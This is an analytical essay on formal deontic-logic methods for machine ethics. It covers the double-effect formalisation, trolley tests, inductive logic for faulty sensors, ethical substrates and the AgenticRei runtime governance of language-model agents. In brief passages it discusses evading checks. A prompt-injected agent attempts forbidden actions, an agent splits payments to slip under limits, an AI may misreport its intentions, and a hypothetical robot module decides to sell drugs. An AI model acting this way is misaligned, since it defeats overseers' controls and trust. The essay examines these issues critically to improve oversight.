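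Govindarajulu and colleagues give an example in which John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is both. The first call to the prover fails because the prover receives the two beliefs and the goal as three unrelated atoms. The system then reasons within John's beliefs to add the combined belief, and the next call succeeds.

They call the algorithm a sketch and leave proofs of its soundness and completeness to future work. A sound prover proves only conclusions that the rules support, and a complete one proves all of them. Until someone shows that ShadowProver is sound, accepting its proof that an action is permitted depends partly on trusting the program.

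### The doctrine as a set of conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine of double effect partly because it plays a role in many legal systems and matches people's choices in experiments. They also cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged robots and humans differently in moral dilemmas. A rule that fits how people judge humans may therefore not fit what they expect of a robot.

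The formalization needs background formulas Γ, a situation σ, a time horizon H, and a function μ that gives each fluent a numerical utility at each moment. An action α by agent *a* at time *t* complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net utility exceeds a threshold γ. For each moment after *t* up to H, one adds the utilities of the fluents that α initiates and subtracts those of the fluents it terminates. The total over all moments must be greater than γ.
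- **F3a:** The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 would still hold without the other good effects.
- **F3b:** It is not provable that the agent intends any bad effect.
- **F4:** It is provable that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

A further condition, F5, requires the agent to prefer not to be in a situation where it has to cause the harm. The paper leaves out F5 because it involves reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances.

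The formula for F1 does not match its description. It reads

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)),

which means that nobody can prove the action is *not* forbidden. Any consistent code that forbids the action satisfies this formula, and a code that explicitly permits the action fails it. There are two ways to correct it. Removing the first ¬ gives "the action is not provably forbidden", and changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives "the action is provably not forbidden". Only the latter preserves the 2006 standard, under which a robot may not take an action on which its code is silent. A later passage lists ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) among the facts a checker needs about a machine, which favours the stricter reading.

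### Testing whether harm is a means

The test for F4 removes from Γ every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, and the bad effect comes before it, the bad effect counts as a means to it. In the paper's example, someone throws a stone at a window. The window would not break without the stone, so the throw is more than a side effect.

The formula for this test also has a slip. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* defines the set of formulas that don't mention the things in question, which is the set the test needs. Both the preprint and the conference version then appear to subtract this set from Γ, which would leave only the formulas that do mention them. The prose and examples make the intended test clear.

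The intended test has a more serious problem when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. The paper acknowledges this with the example of a bat hitting a window, where removing the bat and the window also removes the breakage, whatever caused it. The same problem arises when a painkiller relieves a patient's pain but damages her kidneys. The damage involves the patient, so the test deletes every formula about her, including those from which her relief follows. The kidney damage then counts as a means to the relief, and F4 rejects the drug, even though the doctrine exists to permit actions such as giving medicine despite a harmful side effect.

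### Two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formalization on two of the 19 trolley problems that Hauser and colleagues had put to human subjects. A runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 to track 2, where it will kill P3. In the push case, the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which will stop the trolley and kill P3.

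Each death has a utility of −1 and everything else has 0, with a threshold of 0.5. Two deaths prevented and one caused give a net gain of 1 per moment, so both actions pass F2. (This treats the deaths of P1 and P2 as fluents that the action terminates, although neither person has died yet.)

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
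| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Pass | Fail |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds in total, and both actions passed. Only F4 separates the two actions. If P3 is removed, the trolley in the switch case still turns onto track 2 and the two people live, but in the push case nothing stops the trolley. These verdicts match the usual reading of the doctrine.

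The intention operator contributes little to this result. The programmers gave the agent an obligation to save P1 and P2, to resemble experiments that instruct people to save them. The rule that derives intentions from obligations then produces the good intention for F3a. The syntax allows obligations only about whether an action happens, so it does not permit an obligation that two people not die. The agent has no recorded intention to kill P3 in either case, even when its plan depends on the trolley hitting P3.

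This matters for Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, a variant that the authors say their version also covers. The doctrine allows harm to serve as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Dropping F4 is the obvious way to obtain this variant, but a robot using only F1 to F3 could push P3 onto the track.

### The missing condition

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied F5 later in 2017. They split it into a desire to be in a situation that offers a harmless permissible action, and a belief that in such a situation the agent would not perform the harmful one. Deriving the desire took about 0.78 seconds and the belief 8.378 seconds.

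The belief contains a counterfactual, "if φ were true, ψ would be true". Their definition makes it provable from Γ when some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ. (A counterfactual with an impossible φ is always provable.) This definition is too permissive, as one of their examples shows. Suppose Γ contains "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". Using only the first statement, we can prove that Socrates would not be human if he were not mortal, but using only the second, we can prove that he would still be human. So even if we can prove that a robot would refrain from harm in better circumstances, we may also be able to prove that it wouldn't.

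### Limits on speed and certainty

F3b and the weaker reading of F1 both require that something *not* be provable. First-order logic is undecidable, so no program can confirm unprovability in every case. In their work on counterfactuals, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord check whether a set of formulas is consistent by looking for a contradiction until a time limit expires. If they find none, they treat the set as consistent. Longer limits make this approximation better.

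Under the 2006 proposal, a robot that ran out of time had no permission to act. If a time limit applied to F3b in the same way as to the consistency checks, running out of time would count in favour of the action. An incomplete prover would create the same risk, because it could miss a proof that the agent intends harm. New information can also reverse the verdict, because a bad intention that was not provable from the old formulas may be provable from the new ones.

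Speed is a further limit. The trolley cases have about 40 formulas, compared with the four million that Bringsjord and colleagues thought provers could handle in 2006, and took roughly four seconds in total. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also tested 16 counterfactual problems with 2 to 15 premises each. Proving the intended counterfactuals took 2.496 seconds on average and 11.14 at most. Trying to prove absurd ones, as a check, took 19.7 seconds on average and 120.67 at most, mainly because of time limits.

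Run times depend on more than the number of formulas, so these results don't refute the 2006 estimate, but they don't support extending it to DCEC either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems and suggest a library of reusable proof patterns. They are cautiously optimistic because software verification routinely overcomes similar difficulties.

### Self-sacrifice, weakness of will and virtue

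The ordinary doctrine would forbid a robot to stop the trolley by throwing itself in front of it, since its own destruction would be the means. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe an extended version that allows harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. This version also requires the agent to *believe* that the action is not forbidden and has high enough net utility, so a misinformed robot can comply.

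Another extension, *Akratic Robots and the Computational Logic Thereof* (2014), by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and two colleagues, concerns akrasia, or giving in to a temptation to violate one's moral principles. An akratic agent knows its duty but does something else. The 2017 rules exclude such an agent because they turn known duties into intentions and intentions into actions, so a logic of akrasia has to weaken at least one of these rules.

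The third extension concerns virtue ethics, which judges actions by what a virtuous person would do. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) formalizes Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn virtues from those they admire. In the formal version, an agent admires another's action if it takes pleasure in the action and believes that the total utility is positive. An agent whose actions the learner admires often enough becomes an exemplar, and the learner generalizes from the exemplar's behaviour, for instance from honesty towards Jack and Jill to honesty towards everyone.

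In their simulation, a seller truthfully describes one new item and one old one while another agent, who already regards the seller as an exemplar, watches. When asked about a third item, the observer answers truthfully, a result the prover derives in 3.6 seconds. However, the observer has learned a narrower trait than honesty. It states what it believes when it also believes that saying so has positive utility, which does not commit it to disclosing a defect when the disclosure would have negative utility.

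The definition of admiration has a similar weakness. The push in the trolley case has positive net utility, so an onlooker who was pleased by it would admire it and might learn to imitate it. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), also required that an admirable action have no bad effects, which rules out the push but also rules out throwing the switch.

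## What a proof of permission guarantees about a machine in the world

The methods described so far prove that an action complies with a set of formulas. People on a hospital ward care about what the robot does there, which the proof establishes only if the formulas describe the ward correctly and the robot acts on the result.

### The case for proof

Bringsjord and colleagues gave three reasons in 2006 for relying on logic. First, ethicists since Aristotle have stated theories and dilemmas in sentences and reasoned about them logically. Even utilitarians, who may attach numbers to outcomes, have to state and defend in words what one ought to do. Second, logic has been remarkably effective in computer science, which grew out of it. Third, logic gives grounds for trust, because a valid proof from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, which a run of successful tests does not. The group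 did not claim that other approaches must fail, only that it did not see one that would work.

The point about ethicists concerns how people justify moral claims. It supports giving overseers an argument they can read, but it doesn't show that a robot must decide by deduction, since a good nurse often acts well without working through an argument.

The argument from trust is stronger, but it depends on the proof's premises. A proof that a robot may give a certain dose uses the ethical code, general truths about medicine, and particulars such as the patient's weight and the drug in the syringe. The robot gets these particulars from sensors and records, whose reliability people determine by testing. A proof therefore removes doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises themselves remain uncertain. It also relies on the prover, and ShadowProver's soundness remains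 unproved.

### From an English code to formulas

The 2006 paper also gave a practical reason for formalizing ethics. Machines were "unable to work directly with natural language", so nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to obey them. This reason no longer holds, because language models now follow written instructions.

The argument from trust remains, but a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from some formulas, not that the formulas mean what their authors intended. For example, the misprinted formula for F1 in the double-effect conditions lets forbidden actions through, and a checker would still accept every correct proof from it.

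Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how five language models reason about obligation and permission. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another in 640 problems built from 11 patterns. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 84% right without examples and 97% when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern. Without examples, it scored 94% on sentences that agreed with common sense and 72% on sentences that contradicted it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

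We can learn little about current models from these scores, but the errors are still instructive. Most of the models did poorly at inferring "permitted" from "obligatory". Given the premise that you must take care of your health, GPT-4o rejected the inference that you "can choose to" do so. It interpreted the phrase to mean that taking care is optional, which is a natural reading. The benchmark counts this as an error because it treats the phrase as a plain statement of permission. The two answers rest on different translations of the English, and each is correct under its own translation.

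Ordinary usage and SDL also conflict in three of the 11 patterns, and the benchmark follows ordinary usage in all three. "You may travel to Japan or France" normally means that the traveller may pick either country. In SDL, however, ¬O¬(A ∨ B) does not imply ¬O¬A. If an engineer translated "the robot may give drug A or drug B" word for word, the robot could not prove that either drug was permitted, so it would give neither.

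Even with perfect translation, people would still have to be able to write the code. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar argues that they cannot do this for general-purpose agents. As such agents become more capable, the number of situations they may face grows enormously, and nobody can write and enforce a list of declarative rules that covers them all, just as nobody can for human beings. Any list will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret it. If people did all the interpreting, the agents would be much less useful. Lazar concludes that AI systems need "normative competence", the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons, and that external controls on AI systems also need automated normative judgment.

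Bringsjord and colleagues accepted part of this in advance, writing that their approach could not work for every robot in every environment. They strongly recommended against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which machines to build. Lazar accepts that restricting an agent's abilities or range can remove the need for interpretation, but thinks that this gives up a lot of value and will become harder as systems improve.

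The clear-English test is too weak for the method, though. "Do not harm non-combatants" is clear English, but a robot still has to work out who is a non-combatant. A robot that needs proof of permission does nothing when its code has a gap, which may have bad results but is at least predictable. If a rule is ambiguous, however, the engineers must choose a reading, and the robot may then prove that it is allowed to do something its overseers would have refused.

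Lazar's alternative offers no guarantee either. Lazar acknowledges that research on it has so far mostly studied whether models recognize and understand reasons, and that an agent may know the right action without being inclined to take it.

### From perception to predicates

A robot with the right formulas still has to determine when a predicate such as "harm" applies. Connecting a symbol to the things it is meant to refer to is called grounding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked how the symbols of a formal system could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who interpret it, and compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

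Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem and concluded that none works, because each assumes some of the meaning it is supposed to explain. Bringsjord (2015), in *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, also holds that the problem is open. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that the only sensible version of the problem is how to explain and reproduce the behavioural function of meaning in artificial agents. Provable compliance requires solving only this practical version. The overseers can decide what "harm" means, but the robot has to apply the word in the cases where they would.

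In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an AI that locks a gun when its use would be unethical, and imagine it at the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The AI locks the gunman's rifle in the car park. If he attacks people with a knife instead, the AI leaves the police officers' guns working, because the doctrine of double effect permits them to shoot him to save others.

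The lock is based on the rule that nobody may deprive an innocent person of the ability to pursue their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect permits it. On a laptop, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the gunman's rifle must lock. In another simulation, it took three seconds to prove that a gun used against him must not lock.

The premises are much harder to establish. Killing may be ethical in self-defence, and the paper handles that exception with the clause "Since the AI rules out self-defense", without explaining how the AI does so. The paper does require a guarding AI to be able to find out what a person intends and whether the action is forbidden. If two people in a car park point guns at each other, the AI must work out who threatened whom and what each of them believed. In the simulation, the gun locks once the AI has proved that shooting is impermissible and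 has failed to prove an exception. Someone acting in self-defence could therefore be disarmed if that was hard to prove.

Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that attackers can get guns with no AI in them, as the attackers of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* did in Paris. They reply that AI systems elsewhere in a "sensor-rich city" could detect such attackers on their way and stop them. This enlarges the perceptual task, because the system must now recognize dangerous intentions across a whole city.

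The method is better suited to another of their examples, a car that refuses to drive if the driver's blood alcohol is above 0.08%. This rule depends on one quantity that an instrument can measure, and it has an agreed threshold. However, a rule this simple hardly needs a theorem prover.

### Reasoning with unreliable senses

In DCEC, every perception counts as knowledge, so a sensor error gives the prover a false premise. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, address this problem with an inductive version of the calculus, IDCEC. They begin with a disagreement that deduction alone cannot resolve, in which Alice sees a blue cube on a table while Bob, beside her, sees an orange sphere.

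In IDCEC, beliefs have 11 possible strengths, from 5 ("certain") through 0 ("counterbalanced") to −5 ("certainly not"). The new rules include these:

- Perceiving φ supports a belief in φ of strength 4, "evident". Strength 5 is reserved for mathematics.
- Hearing φ from another agent supports a belief of strength 1, "more likely than not".
- If several beliefs are consistent and together imply φ, the belief in φ is as strong as the weakest of them.
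- A belief carries forward in time unless the agent can prove that it no longer holds.

The paper presents these as additions to the rules of DCEC, which include the steps from perception to knowledge and from knowledge to truth. Taken literally, this means IDCEC still treats every perception as true, so the intended system has to drop or restrict the older rules.

In one simulation, a program called the adjudicator must decide whether people working on an unknown device in a building pose a threat. It receives reports from two drones and a ground vehicle with radar that penetrates walls.

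| Step | Evidence | Strength of belief in a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The high-altitude drone sees only the building | 0 |
| 2 | Dust blocks the low-altitude drone's camera | 0 |
| 3 | The radar detects two men around a device | 1 ("more likely than not") |
| 4 | The dust clears and the camera shows a car engine | −2 ("unlikely") |

The adjudicator withdraws its suspicion when better evidence arrives, which DCEC's rules for belief do not allow. But the engineers chose how much each source counts, a quarter for the radar and a half for the camera, so a clear radar detection with strength 4 supports a belief of strength 1. They also wrote the rules for which objects count as signs of a threat. These choices do not follow from the logic, and a proof of the adjudicator's conclusion is only as good as they are.

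IDCEC is a better model of a machine with fallible sensors, but it lacks the certainty that made proof attractive. A permission that depends on what the robot perceives can have a strength of at most 4, and one that depends on a colleague's word can have a strength of only 1. The 2006 proposal has no partial permissions, so overseers would have to decide how strong a belief must be before the robot may act on it.

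The weakest-premise rule also doesn't account for how many premises are uncertain. If 20 independent premises each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 36%, but the rule would give the conclusion the same rating as any single premise. The authors prefer levels of likelihood because people rarely reason with probabilities and often misuse them, but the risk of error still grows with each uncertain premise.

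A robot that needs proof before it acts copes better with missing information than with false information. The laboratory's robot PERI.2 solves a puzzle by placing nine pieces on a board according to visual clues. When the researchers hid three clues with a fog machine, PERI.2 could not prove where the pieces belonged and did not solve the puzzle. If it had misread a clue instead, it might have found a valid proof and put a piece in the wrong place.

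### From a verdict to an action

The verdict must also control what the machine does. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed that engineers could build a new system around their double-effect conditions or add the conditions as a checking layer to an existing system, such as a neural network. The layer would need information about what the system intends. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the doctrine.

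The "gray box" requirement is that a checker must be able to establish, at any time, what the system intends and whether an action is forbidden to it. A conventional planner can meet this requirement if someone has classified its actions as forbidden or not, because its designers give it an explicit goal. A trained network's designers may know only the reward it learned to maximize, which does not reveal its intentions. For instance, winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational agents don't expect to succeed, so they don't intend to win it.

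Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider complete black boxes "impossible to verify". People could ask such a system to state its intentions, but they would have to trust it to report them honestly. The same applies to a language model that explains its plans in fluent English.

A check also has to be difficult to bypass. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argue that every robot's operating system needs an "ethical substrate" between its sensors and motors and its higher-level software. Without one, thieves could steal a military robot and delete its ethical software, or a new module could cause harm that nobody foresaw. In their example of the second risk, a healthcare company installs an empathy module in robots that care for dying patients. Because one patient's daughter will be left destitute, the module decides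 that the robot should make and sell methamphetamine.

They demonstrate the second problem with a few formulas. The new module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs. The patient needs money, the robot can get money only by selling drugs, selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes a check on its own, but when the formulas are combined, the prover SNARK finds a contradiction. (SDL alone would not yield one, because it does not carry an obligation across ordinary factual conditionals. The encoding has to assume that these conditionals also hold in the ideal worlds.)

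The substrate could then reject the new module or repair the formulas with as few changes as possible. But deleting the ban on illegal acts would remove the contradiction with one change, so a repair also needs a ranking of the rules by importance. The check on modules also depends on lists of what each module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. If a neural network's list did not match its behaviour, the check could pass a dangerous module.

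The laboratory's own system did not meet the requirement in 2015. It ran its ethical reasoner only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so a classification error could make it skip the ethical check. In the 2021 gun paper, Bringsjord and colleagues propose putting ethical controls into "immutable" hardware to guard against hackers. Such controls would be harder to remove but also harder to correct. If a manufacturer had built the misprinted formula for F1 into a chip, it would have to replace the chip to fix the error.

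### Checking a language-model agent from outside

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply a similar idea to software agents that run on language models. Their prototype, AgenticRei, checks each action against rules in Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The software intercepts a tool call or a message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource.
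2. **Evaluate.** A rule engine returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". A missing rule, an error or a timeout leads to "default-deny".
3. **Apply.** The software lets a permitted action proceed. Otherwise it blocks the action and reports a policy violation to the agent.

The language model has no part in the decision, so AgenticRei still blocks a forbidden action if a malicious instruction hidden in a web page leads the agent to attempt it. Denial by default also preserves the 2006 standard, under which an action is not permitted just because the code does not address it.

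Rei can attach duties to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the organization's chief information security officer. AgenticRei records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline, but cannot make the agent send the notice. It enforces the rule that agents take only permitted actions, but it just monitors whether they perform obligatory ones.

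In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the query itself. The engine is fast because it works out the consequences of the policy when it loads and then only has to look up each action. Because the rules do not mention beliefs or intentions, AgenticRei can control a model that fails the gray-box requirement, but it cannot apply a principle such as double effect.

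AgenticRei's decisions depend on correct labels. A ban on reading protected health information automatically covers genetic test results if the system's vocabulary classes them as such information. But one of the sample policies lets any agent read public documents, so an agent could read the same results if someone had mislabelled them as public. Denial by default protects against a missing label but not a wrong one. Joshi and colleagues measured the system's speed but not the accuracy of its labels. Lazar's point about external controls applies here, since someone or something must use judgement to assign the labels. Because AgenticRei judges each action separately, an agent might also avoid a limit on large payments by making several small ones.

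The sample policy for payments also shows how difficult translation is. Joshi and colleagues want to stop an agent from making high-value payments without a treasury officer's approval. But the policy's only permission to make payments requires this approval whatever the amount, so denial by default would block small payments too. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a language model might in future translate written requirements into rules, which would then be formally verified. Verification could detect conflicting rules, but this policy contains no conflict that would reveal the mistake. Someone would have to notice that the agent should be able to make a small payment and test whether it can.
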